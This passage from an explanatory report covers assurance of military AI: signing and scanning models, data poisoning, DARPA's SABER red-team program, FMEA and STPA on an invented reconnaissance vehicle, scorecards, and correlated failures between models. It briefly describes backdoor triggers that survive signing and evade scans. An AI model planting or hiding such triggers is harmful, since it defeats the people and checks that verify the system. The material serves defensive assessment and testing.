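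To protect a finished model, the developer can add a digital signature to the file using a secret key, and each drone refuses a file whose signature doesn't match. This stops an attacker who controls only the update server, but not one who has stolen the key. A model poisoned in training still gets a valid signature, because the developer signs it afterwards.

Scanning software can find malicious code in a model file or known flaws in a library, but these scans do not detect a hidden trigger, because the trigger consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

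Access control limits who can read or change data, and logs record what those people do. These measures would have addressed Chiulli's main complaints, but they help less against labelers and engineers whose jobs require access. Requiring a second person to approve changes would make sabotage harder but would slow every update. Strict controls can also lead users to work around them. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and moving vehicles, until commanders pressed vendors to replace this with a single login.

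### Testing by friendly attackers

DARPA started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team for military AI, a group that attacks its own side's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says, much as the National Academies do, that researchers have mostly attacked AI with full access to the model, so the results may not carry over to the battlefield. But an enemy can also combine methods, and Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, said that nobody had fully explored how such combinations could cause real harm in battle.

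DARPA's SABER program plans a 24-month series of exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The attacking teams may use physical deception, cyberattacks and electronic warfare as well as attacks on the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also includes tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs among the attacks.

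The work is at an early stage. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a second award of about $4.7 million that month but does not name the company. DARPA's program page gives no test results. If the 24 months began with these contracts, the program will run until early 2028.

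A red team can prove that an attack works, but its failure to find one is weaker evidence that none exists. It has limited time and is unlikely to guess a trigger that an attacker chose from millions of possible symbols or phrases. Its findings also become outdated as attackers adapt to each defense. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends competitions in which many people attack the same systems, since they will try more ideas than one team would. SABER's scope excludes language models, so its teams won't examine assistants that read documents an enemy may have written.

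## Failure lists, hazard analysis and reliability scorecards

A red team needs a working system to attack, but engineers can find many faults earlier, during design, when changes cost little. Their tools include lists of known failure modes, step-by-step analyses of how a design could go wrong, and scorecards that rate the developer's work.

### The Army's Failure Mode Wheel and AI scorecard

The AI Failure Mode Wheel is an interactive chart of 31 ways an AI system can fail. The US Army's Center for Reliability Growth built it for program managers, developers and users, who can go through the list early in a project and decide which failure modes apply to their system. Bond describes it as a "living" tool, so the list may change.

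The center also adapted its assessments of ordinary equipment into an AI scorecard. Evaluators use it to rate how well a developer has handled matters such as model selection, data quality and configuration management (tracking which version of each model, dataset and program is in use). According to CSIAC, the designers of such a tool start from the failure modes, identify engineering practices that would prevent them, and break those practices into elements. An evaluator then compares the developer's planned and completed work with each element.

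*Center for Reliability Growth* (Bond, 2022) doesn't list the 31 modes, the scorecard's elements or any weights. Users need a Defense Department access card and a government network connection to open the tools. Others can request copies, but according to Bond, only US government organizations and their contractors may receive the software, and the center can refuse a request. An independent researcher therefore can't check whether the Wheel leaves out an important failure mode.

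In February 2026 the Army merged the center's parent organization with another analysis group to form the Transformation Decision Analysis Center, which still offers both tools. Lt. Gen. McCurry, whose command oversees the new center, called its staff "our institutional safeguard against wishful thinking" (Bond, 2026, *Army Activates Transformation Decision Analysis Center*).

A public list gives some idea of what such a tool might contain. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, reproduce 31 root causes of AI failure that another researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School had compiled:

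| Where the cause lies | Number of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7 | Wrong labels |
| Collection and checking of data | 4 | Poor collection methods |
| Algorithm | 4 | A model that fits its training data too closely |
| Data used in operation | 3 | A type of data the system can't handle |
| Complexity of the situation | 2 | Too many options to consider |
| Operator's trust and training | 4 | Overreliance |
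| Operator's mistakes | 3 | Accidental misuse |
| Attack | 4 | False data planted by an enemy |

The matching total may be a coincidence, since the Wheel lists failure modes and this table counts causes. In one of Nagy and Miller's examples, someone labels a 1,500-meter-high navigation point as 1,500 feet high. A weapon that uses this label treats the ground as about 460 meters high and may fly into the terrain.

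Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 causes by at least 15 functions of a weapon, such as navigation and arming, to get 465 combinations. Considering each one for 15 minutes would take a team about 116 hours. The team would still not know which combinations deserve attention first, and it would miss any cause that isn't on the list.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) ranks the possible failures of one particular system. The example here is an invented reconnaissance vehicle about the size of a golf cart. Its mission is to drive 6 kilometers to a ridge at night, watch a road junction until dawn, report every military vehicle correctly and return. Its recognition model looks for military vehicles, and its radio sends each detection to headquarters, where a symbol appears on the commander's map. If the vehicle loses radio contact for two minutes, it drives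 home by itself.

A team analyzing this vehicle would take these steps:

1. List its parts and what each one has to do.
2. For each part, write down the ways in which it could fail.
3. Describe the causes of each failure and its effect on the mission.
4. Rate its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it, each from 1 to 10.
5. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.
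6. Change the design, starting with the highest numbers, and rate it again.

The first round might give these results:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the mission | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition model | Labels a farm truck as a missile launcher | Possible strike on civilians | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Camera | Dust blurs the lens | Missed vehicles | 6 | 5 | 5 | 150 |
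| Clock | Runs a minute slow | Moving trucks in the wrong place on the map | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
| Radio | Enemy jams the link | No reports arrive | 7 | 6 | 2 | 84 |
| Battery | Runs down early in the cold | Vehicle stranded | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 |

The ranking helps the team decide what to fix first, but the numbers are less exact than they look. If one engineer rates the clock's likelihood as 3 instead of 2, its risk priority rises from 144 to 216 and it moves above the camera in the ranking. Very different failures can also get the same number. A failure that could kill someone, rated 9, 2 and 4, scores 72, and so does a nuisance rated 3, 6 and 4.

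Likelihood is especially hard to rate for a learned model. Engineers can estimate how often a battery will fail from years of records, but the model's error rate may double when the vehicle moves from desert to forest. The likelihood of jamming depends on what the enemy decides to do. Pan and colleagues add that incident reports can help a team identify causes but don't give rates, because they rarely record how often the system was used.

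The likelihoods are even more uncertain when the system doesn't exist yet. Five students at the Naval Postgraduate School faced this problem when they analyzed AI aids for air and missile defense in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021). They drew trees that connect each hazard to its possible causes, such as faulty training data or a crew that distrusts the machine, and rated the risks as low, moderate or high. They based their scenarios partly on their own experience (two worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine officer), so another team might have chosen different scenarios and found different hazards.

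The third rating, difficulty of detection, can make a human check look better than it is. Suppose the designers require the operator to look at a picture before a launcher symbol appears on the map. They then lower the rating from 8 to 4, which halves the risk priority to 144, without having measured how many wrong labels the operator catches.

A similar problem affects Nagy and Miller's proposal for weapons. The Navy's safety rules require a strict code check for functions whose failure would be especially serious, but this check is impractical for a learned model. Nagy and Miller propose adding human involvement to lower the function's criticality rating so that it no longer needs the check. They do examine whether the operator can observe, predict and direct the machine, which is more than a formal approval step. Even so, the Patriot crew had the final decision when it shot down the Tornado.

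Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by adding failures in the connections between parts, in a system's stored memory and in its behavior, such as exceeding its authority. For the vehicle, that would mean adding rows for the message from the recognition model to the map and for the decision to drive home, both of which a list of only physical parts would omit.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

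Analysts using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, start with the losses they want to prevent and look for instructions that could lead to them. STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or likelihood, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which examines its use on machine learning. The Center for Reliability Growth also offers STPA because many failures come from unexpected interactions between parts, software and people when nothing has broken.

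For the reconnaissance vehicle, the team might name three losses: the enemy ambushes a friendly convoy at the junction, the enemy captures the vehicle, and friendly forces strike a civilian truck. The team then draws a diagram of who controls what. The commander gives orders to the operator, the operator sends commands to the vehicle's software, and the software controls the motors and camera. Arrows in the other direction show the information that comes back, such as pictures, position and map symbols.

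Next, the team takes each instruction and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the software's instruction to drive home, the results might be:

| How the instruction goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The vehicle stays after an enemy patrol has seen it |
| The software gives it at the wrong moment | The vehicle leaves while a convoy is relying on its watch |
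| The software gives it too early or in the wrong order | The vehicle leaves before sending its stored pictures |
| The instruction stays in force too long | The vehicle keeps driving home after the link returns |

Finally, the team works out how each case could happen. For the second row, suppose the enemy jams the radio. Two minutes later, the vehicle turns for home, as designed. The operator sees a "link lost" warning and expects contact to return. The commander's map doesn't show the warning. It also shows no enemy vehicles at the junction, because no reports have arrived, so the commander sends a supply convoy.

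Apart from the jammed radio, everything in this story works as its designers intended. Jamming has a low number in the FMEA table because the operator notices a lost link immediately. A careful FMEA team might still think of the commander's map, but the method does not prompt the team to examine a display that is working properly.

The team can turn the story into design requirements. The map could mark the junction "unwatched since 2:14," which would probably take little extra software. The vehicle could return to the ridge if the link comes back within ten minutes. The commander could hold convoys until the operator confirms that the vehicle is in position, though this would sometimes delay supplies unnecessarily.

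STPA has its own gaps. It gives no estimate of how often the enemy jams the radio, so the team can't tell whether the empty map is a weekly danger or a remote one. Dust on the lens might appear only as one of many reasons why the operator gets poor pictures. The two methods therefore give different results for the same vehicle:

| Problem | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Dust on the lens | Found and ranked | Perhaps found, as a cause of poor information |
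| Farm truck labeled as a launcher | Found and ranked | Found, as an operator approving a strike on wrong information |
| Empty map during jamming | Probably missed | Found |
| Hidden trigger in the model | Missed unless the team knows of such attacks | Missed unless the team knows of such attacks |

Using both methods is practical. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a researcher applied each method to three parts of the development of a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours. According to the study, the results can change drastically with the part of the system the analyst chooses to examine. If the team analyzing the reconnaissance vehicle had left the commander out of its diagram, it would have missed the empty map as well.

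Software may eventually help with this search. In January 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported on a small Army contract for a program called GUARD, which maps the links between an AI system's inputs, actions and events. Analysts could use the map to look for unexpected behavior before, during and after field tests.

### From the 2010 scorecard to the current one

Neither analysis reduces risk unless the developer acts on it, and Army scorecards cover whether the developer has. They go back to December 2007, when the Army adopted a new reliability policy because a significant number of its systems had failed to demonstrate the reliability it required. Army analysts then developed a spreadsheet for rating suppliers, which Shepler, in *New Army and DoD Reliability Scorecard*, describes. Its 40 elements fall into eight categories:

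| Category | Elements |
|---|---|
| Requirements and planning | 10 |
| Training and development | 4 |
| Reliability analysis | 6 |
| Reliability testing | 4 |
| Supply chain | 5 |
| Failure tracking | 3 |
| Verification and validation | 4 |
| Reliability improvements | 4 |

An evaluator rates each element as high, medium or low risk, worth 3, 2 or 1 points. The spreadsheet multiplies each element's points by a weight of 1, 2 or 3, which users can't change. It then converts the total to a scale from 1 to 100, where a higher score means higher risk. It leaves out any element marked "not evaluated."

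The standard for a low-risk rating rises as a project advances. At first, for example, the supplier's plan only has to include FMEA. Later, the contract has to require and fund it. Later still, the supplier must have finished the analysis, connected it to tests and used it to influence the design.

*Scorecard Reviews for Improved Software Reliability* (Pohland and Bernreuther, 2014) describes a second scorecard, for software, with 57 elements in seven categories. In a sample of Army systems that combined hardware and software, software caused 52 percent of the failures, and 82 percent in the worst system. Evaluators rate a project's practices without reviewing its code in detail. Pohland and Bernreuther recommend that specialists from several fields rate the project separately and then discuss their differences, and they consider the discussion as useful as the score.

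A general scorecard has since replaced both. According to *U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM) Analysis Center (DAC) RelTools Dashboard* (Goldman, 2024), it has 32 elements in eight categories, from the program plan to fielding and sustainment. An evaluator marks each element as not achieved, partly achieved, fully achieved or not applicable. Goldman describes a summary of the ratings but mentions no weights or overall score. The AI scorecard is a separate tool.

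### A scorecard for the reconnaissance vehicle

A ten-element scorecard for the invented vehicle could work in a similar way. These elements and ratings are invented too and don't come from the Army's AI scorecard. The developer gets 2 points for work that is complete, 1 for work that is partly complete and 0 for work that is missing:

| Element | What 2 points require | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Written limits for terrain, weather and enemy action | 2 |
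| Training data | Images from the intended terrain, with checked labels | 2 |
| Model selection | Comparison of several models on unfamiliar sites | 2 |
| Confidence | Check of stated confidence against accuracy | 2 |
| Failure analysis | FMEA and STPA that led to design changes | 2 |
| Sensors and clock | Automatic checks for frozen, blurred or late data | 2 |
| Operators | Training with false alarms and broken sensors | 2 |
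| Testing under jamming | Full missions under realistic jamming, with recorded results | 0 |
| Configuration management | Record of every model and software version | 2 |
| Monitoring in service | Plan for collecting and studying failures | 2 |

The total is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. A manager who sees only that figure might send the vehicle to a front where the enemy jams radios every night, although nobody knows how it behaves under jamming.

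The verdict depends heavily on how the scorecard combines the ratings. Suppose a project needs 80 percent to pass:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All elements count equally | 18 of 20, or 90% | Pass |
| Jamming tests have a weight of 3, all others 1 | 18 of 24, or 75% | Fail |
| Jamming tests and three other elements have a weight of 3 | 30 of 36, or 83% | Pass |
| Evaluator marks jamming tests "not applicable" | 18 of 18, or 100% | Pass |
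| Critical elements need at least 1 point | Jamming tests have 0 | Fail, whatever the total |

Weights alone don't solve the problem, because a high weight on the jamming tests brings the project below the pass mark, but high weights on three other elements bring it back above. Marking the jamming tests "not applicable" raises the score to 100 percent by removing the only bad rating, though excluding them would be sensible for a vehicle without a radio. A scorecard should therefore require a written reason for every "not applicable," preferably from someone outside the project.

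Requiring a minimum score on critical elements prevents high scores elsewhere from hiding the zero. It can also lead to a more sensible ranking of projects. Suppose a rival vehicle gets 2 points each for jamming tests and four other elements, and 1 point each for the remaining five, for a total of 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. It ranks lower on percentage alone, but it is probably the better candidate for a front where signals are jammed.

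If a minimum score means that a zero for jamming tests stops the project, an evaluator may give 1 point for a single brief test, and the developer may argue that jamming isn't critical. One way to reduce this pressure is to limit where the vehicle can go instead of rejecting it. A vehicle with a zero could still guard a supply depot far from enemy jammers while the developer arranges the missing tests.

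### The Responsible AI Toolkit and a British method

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit is broader than a reliability scorecard and open to the public. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) built it to help projects follow the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. CSIAC's *Webinars* page describes use of the Toolkit as voluntary. According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, users work through six activities, from setting foundations to continuous monitoring. They write short "statements of concern" about the project's risks and can consult these statements as the project develops. For the reconnaissance vehicle, one could be "The vehicle may leave the junction without the commander's knowledge." The Toolkit also includes a guide to sources of risk, a way of assigning each question to the right person, and a list of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source.

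The Toolkit's questions on testing cover much the same faults as the previous sections. CDAO asks teams whether they have tested each component alone and together with the others, and whether they have tested the system against attacks, poisoned data, drift and human error. Users can save their answers as a document, but this part of the Toolkit has no points or pass mark, so good answers can't offset a bad one, but a bad one doesn't stop a project either. Users can also choose which questions they see, so they may miss relevant ones, just as they would by carelessly marking them "not applicable."

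*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by the British researchers Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), takes a narrower and deeper approach, using an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA. An ordinary STPA diagram might show the vehicle's recognition model as a single box. Analysts using DeepSTPA also examine how data is collected and the model is trained, and look for causes of error inside the model's layers. They might notice, for example, that the engineer who approves new versions never sees the pictures in which operators found mistakes.

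Both approaches would lead a team to consider drift. A Toolkit user records whether the team has tested for it, while a DeepSTPA analyst must work out who would notice it, who could order retraining and what information that person receives. DeepSTPA is more likely to expose a missing connection, but it requires specialists and covers fewer subjects. Qi and colleagues demonstrated it on an automatic emergency brake for cars, a simpler case than a vehicle that an enemy is trying to deceive.

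The Toolkit's future is uncertain. In January 2026, a memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with a new strategy, without naming the Toolkit. Under the heading "Responsible AI," the memo rejects models with ideological "tuning" and suppliers' limits on lawful military use. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI.

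According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), Congress required the department, in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, to set up a team by June 2026 that would develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

### Whether good scores mean reliable systems

The main objection to scorecards is that they measure what the developer did, while a commander needs to know how the system performs. Suppose the developer of the reconnaissance vehicle runs 20 missions under jamming and the vehicle completes 8. The element for jamming tests requires only full missions and recorded results, so its rating rises from 0 to 2 and the total rises from 90 to 100 percent, even though the vehicle failed 60 percent of those missions.

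One remedy is to rate the system's results as well as the developer's work. Another is an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a claim about the system is true, with evidence for each step. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach for the Pentagon. The developer might claim that the vehicle completes 90 percent of its missions under jamming of a stated strength. The 8 successes in 20 missions would refute that claim, however well the developer had run the tests.

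An assurance case also brings together evidence that separate teams might never compare. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks a robot's software for known flaws and a safety board that checks its mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, but neither considers whether a misleading image could make it move dangerously. The same robot could get full marks on a scorecard that rates security and safety separately.

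But assurance cases have a weakness too, since someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Courtney reports that each US service sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and attack tests. If the Air Force approves a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy doesn't have to read that evidence before judging a similar model for ships.

Scorecards have two advantages that this objection does not account for. First, evaluators can use them before there is anything to test. An evaluator who notices in the first month that nobody has booked a jamming range can prevent a year's delay that no measurement of performance could have predicted. Second, a developer's habits tend to change more slowly than its models. The January memo calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and each one makes some earlier test results obsolete, but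 a rating of how the developer checks its updates may still hold.

There appears to be no published comparison showing whether projects that score well on any of the Army's scorecards, including the one for AI, later have fewer failures. Shepler planned to compare scores with results and adjust the weights, and expected the scorecard to become a valuable tool for predicting reliability early. Neither Pohland and Bernreuther in 2014 nor Goldman in 2024 reports such a comparison. The finding that software caused 52 percent of failures explains why the Army wanted a software scorecard, but it doesn't show that using the scorecard reduced those failures.

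Shepler's test would also have been too easy for the scorecard to pass. The scorecard gains support when a low-risk project meets its reliability requirement, or when a high-risk project makes changes because of its score and then meets the requirement. Nearly every high-risk project will change something, so its success could count as support even if the changes made no difference.

A fairer test would use finished projects. Evaluators would score each one from the documents that existed before its final tests, without knowing how it turned out. Suppose 21 of the 30 projects they rated low risk had met their requirements (70 percent), compared with 12 of the 30 they rated high risk (40 percent). The scores would be informative, but 9 of the 30 low-risk projects would still have failed, far too many for a good score to replace testing. Two teams should also score the same projects separately,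 because a score that depends on who gives it can't predict much. The Army probably has the records to do this for trucks and radios, but it may not yet have enough finished AI projects.

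## Combining the faults in one estimate of mission success

A commander planning a mission needs one estimate that covers equipment, data, operators and the enemy. The simplest method is to multiply the chances that each of them holds up. For an invented drone mission, the calculation might be:

0.92 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.76

The exponential formula gave a probability of 0.92 that the hardware and software last the whole mission, a 4-hour flight. The recognition model finds the right target with probability 0.95, the operator and machine make no serious mistake working together with probability 0.97, and the drone gets through any attack with probability 0.90. The mission succeeds about 76 percent of the time, which is lower than any of the four figures because any one failure is enough to stop the mission.

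The product can also guide spending. Eliminating every operator mistake would raise success to 79 percent, while eliminating every loss to attack would raise it to 85 percent.

### When multiplying is safe

Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of another. Failures aren't always independent, because a single sandstorm can clog a motor, blur a camera and confuse an operator.

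For a mission that needs every part to work, dependence between the failures can make the estimate of 76 percent at most about 2 points too high. If the four kinds of failure never occur on the same mission, their rates add up to 8 + 5 + 3 + 10 = 26 percent, and the mission succeeds 74 percent of the time. If they overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the 10 percent of missions lost to attack, and success is 90 percent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out these limits, which hold for any kind of dependence.

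That assumes the four inputs are right for this mission, and the bigger worry is that they may not be. If the 0.95 came from desert tests and the model is right only 60 percent of the time in forest, the product falls to 48 percent. The limits are also less useful when the parts are less reliable. If four parts each work 75 percent of the time, the limits are 0 and 75 percent.

### Ten drones and one shared fault

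Dependence does far more damage when a plan relies on spares. Suppose a commander sends ten drones, each succeeds 80 percent of the time, and five must succeed. If they fail independently, the chance that four or fewer succeed is:

P(mission fails) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.006

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k drones succeed. The mission fails about 0.6 percent of the time.

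Now suppose that a single fault, such as a bad software update, disables all ten drones in 10 percent of missions. To keep each drone's overall success rate at 80 percent, let each succeed 88.9 percent of the time in the other missions, since 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.8. Without the shared fault, the mission almost never fails:

P(mission fails) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.10

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared fault makes several units or safeguards fail at once. The mission then fails about 16 times as often, although each drone is as reliable as before. Even a shared fault in 1 percent of missions would raise the failure rate from 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

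Sending more drones doesn't solve the problem:

| Drones sent (5 must succeed) | Mission fails, independent faults | Mission fails, shared fault in 10% of missions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 50% |
| 7 | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.001% | 10% |

With five drones, the shared fault improves the chance of mission success because it concentrates the failures in fewer missions, but with ten or more it sets a minimum chance of mission failure that adding identical spares cannot reduce.

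A maintenance log that lists each drone separately would show 80 percent in both cases. To find the shared fault, analysts need to know which drones failed on the same mission, and they can't learn that from tests that fly one drone at a time.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators. If each generator had failed independently with a 10 percent chance, the odds of losing at least 12 would have been about 1 in 85 billion. But the failures were not independent, because most of the generators stood on low ground behind the same flood wall.

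Pan and colleagues warn that a drone that coordinates a group can similarly become a single point of failure. They add that engineers shouldn't multiply reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent.

### Shared errors between models

Identical copies of a recognition model normally give the same answer to the same picture. Ten drones running these copies may label a truck differently because they see it from slightly different angles, but all ten copies have the same gaps from the same training images. Ten matching labels are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent identifications would be.

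One remedy is to use different models. Engineers tried this with hand-written software by having separate teams write programs for the same task. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which showed that such programs can still fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) concludes that the gains can be significant but are usually well below what they would be if the programs failed independently.

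The most relevant evidence on recognition comes from a driving simulator. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often every detector in a group was wrong about the same object or raised the same false alarm. They started with one model from YOLO, a popular family of detectors:

| Detectors | Share of cases in which all were wrong |
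|---|---|
| One YOLO model | 19.4% |
| With a second YOLO model | 14.5–15.6% |
| With SSD, a different design | 15.3% |
| With FCOS, another different design | 7.8% |
| Five different designs | 4.4% |
| One YOLO model with five cameras | 9.7% |

If two detectors were each wrong 19.4 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 3.8 percent of cases. With a second YOLO model, the joint error rate was still far higher than that. Adding FCOS helped much more, but adding SSD helped no more than adding another YOLO model, so using a different design does not guarantee different errors.

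The system also has to identify which detector is right. Using five cameras made it more likely that at least one view was correct, but the combined output scored worse. Its mean average precision fell from 52 to 39 when the software accepted every detection, and to 31 when all five views had to agree. Part of the drop probably came from comparing boxes from the side cameras with positions in the center camera's picture. Five different detector designs scored 56 when the software accepted every detection and 41 when all five had to agree. These results come from a single simulated town without military vehicles, but they show that redundancy can help or hurt depending on how the software combines detections.

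Language models also share errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another and fixed rules scored the results. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the missions in which at least one failed. They report that such agents each fail about 39 percent of the time, so if the failures were independent, the figure would be roughly 24 percent. One agent's mistake may have caused some of the other's, but using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap. Choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

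*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice would give 33 percent, though some of the difference is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A more troubling result is that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When a model graded a weaker one, it tended to overstate the weaker model's accuracy, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. An army that uses one language model to check another's intelligence summary could have the same problem.

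*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than they appear, because the study measured error as the difference between each forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

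None of these experiments used fielded weapons, so their percentages shouldn't go directly into a mission estimate. Two military suppliers' products may be less alike than two YOLO models, or more alike if both started from the same open model and public images. To find out, the army would have to run both products on the same images and count the shared errors.

Counting shared errors two models at a time may not be enough either. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three parts each work 60 percent of the time, and both parts in any pair work at the same time 46.5 percent of the time. All three could work at the same time in anywhere from 33 to 46.5 percent of missions. A common statistical model gives 39 percent. More data on the parts and pairs would only make that estimate look more precise, even if the true figure were 33 percent.

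### Operators who see the same display

An operator can share the machine's errors too. Suppose a model mislabels 5 percent of vehicles, and an operator who looks at the same pictures misjudges 10 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5 percent of cases. But the model makes most of its mistakes on blurred pictures, which are also hard for people. If the operator misjudges half of the vehicles that the model mislabels, both are wrong in 2.5 percent of cases, five times as many. An operator who sees only the symbol on the map has nothing to check it against, so the figure could approach 5 percent even without automation bias.

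Scharre writes that "three separate, independent systems failed" in the 2003 Tornado shooting: the Patriot's identification of the target, the IFF query and the human operator. These were not fully independent, because the computer and the crew both relied on the missing IFF reply. If three independent safeguards each failed in 5 percent of cases, all three would fail together in one case in 8,000. If one missing reply could defeat all three, they might fail together as often as one case in 20.

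An operator's check is more independent when it uses different evidence, such as a flight schedule or a call to the nearest air base. This takes time, and it fails if both sources come from the same database, as the reviewers' sources did before the Minab strike.

### An enemy that chooses the conditions

The 0.90 for resistance to attack is more likely than the other three numbers to change quickly, because an enemy learns which attacks work and repeats them.

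Suppose 1 of 20 camouflage patterns defeats a recognition model. If the enemy chose a pattern at random for each mission, the model would fail in 5 percent of missions. An enemy that tries a new pattern each time, and can see the result, will find the one that works after 10 or 11 missions on average. If it then uses that pattern every time and the army doesn't respond, the model will fail in about 90 of the first 100 missions. If all the drones use the same model, the enemy can also use the pattern to cause a common-cause failure whenever it chooses.

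Planners can handle this in three main ways. Suppose drones can take a northern or a southern route, and the enemy has one jammer. The table shows the chance of success:

| Route | Jammer in the north | Jammer in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 30% | 90% |
| Southern | 80% | 50% |

With *scenario estimates*, the planner gives each case a probability. If the jammer was in each place half the time last month, the northern route should succeed 60 percent of the time and the southern route 65 percent, so the planner picks the southern route. This method makes good use of intelligence reports but relies on the enemy continuing to behave the same way. Once the enemy notices the pattern and leaves the jammer in the south, the southern route's chance of success drops to 50 percent.

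A *worst-case estimate* takes the lowest chance of success for each route, 30 percent in the north and 50 percent in the south. The planner again chooses the southern route but expects only a 50 percent chance of success. The chance is at least that high wherever the jammer is, provided the enemy uses only the attacks on the list. A second jammer or a false navigation signal could lower it. The method also ignores how likely or costly each attack is, so it can lead a commander to cancel a mission over an attack the enemy would hardly ever use.

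In a *game model*, each side chooses in response to the other. If the planner picks the northern route at random one time in three, the mission succeeds 63 percent of the time wherever the enemy puts the jammer. This is better than the worst case because the enemy cannot predict the route. But a game model requires more information than the other methods, including the enemy's options, goals and knowledge, and a mistake in any of these can make its precise answer wrong. It can also miss attacks that nobody thought of.

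For the original drone mission, a planner could report a second estimate for the strongest jamming on the list. If that jamming reduced the last factor from 0.90 to 0.50, success would fall from 76 to 42 percent. Reporting both figures would show a commander this drop, which a single average would hide, and the commander could then ask how likely that jamming is.

### Perrow's normal accidents

All these calculations cover only failures that somebody has listed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail in ways nobody listed. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before people can step in. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could fail together and 161,700 sets of three, far more than a design team could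 study one by one.

Scharre's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened automatically, but it stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed 8 minutes to find the closed valve and 2 hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was ordinary, but few analysts would have listed the combination.

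Scharre applies the argument to autonomous weapons, which he defines as weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Even rare errors become likely with enough use. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. With 2 million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error each time, the chance of at least one fatal error is 86 percent.

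Scharre adds that an enemy will search for these weaknesses, and that the damage depends on how long a fault continues before someone stops it. If 20 launchers with the same fault each fire at one friendly aircraft an hour, a crew that stops them after 10 minutes limits the damage to about 3 shots. If nobody can intervene for 6 hours, the launchers could fire 120 times if they had enough ammunition. Scharre calls this danger "mass fratricide." He thinks a person who approves each shot won't prevent every accident but can keep one accident from turning into many.

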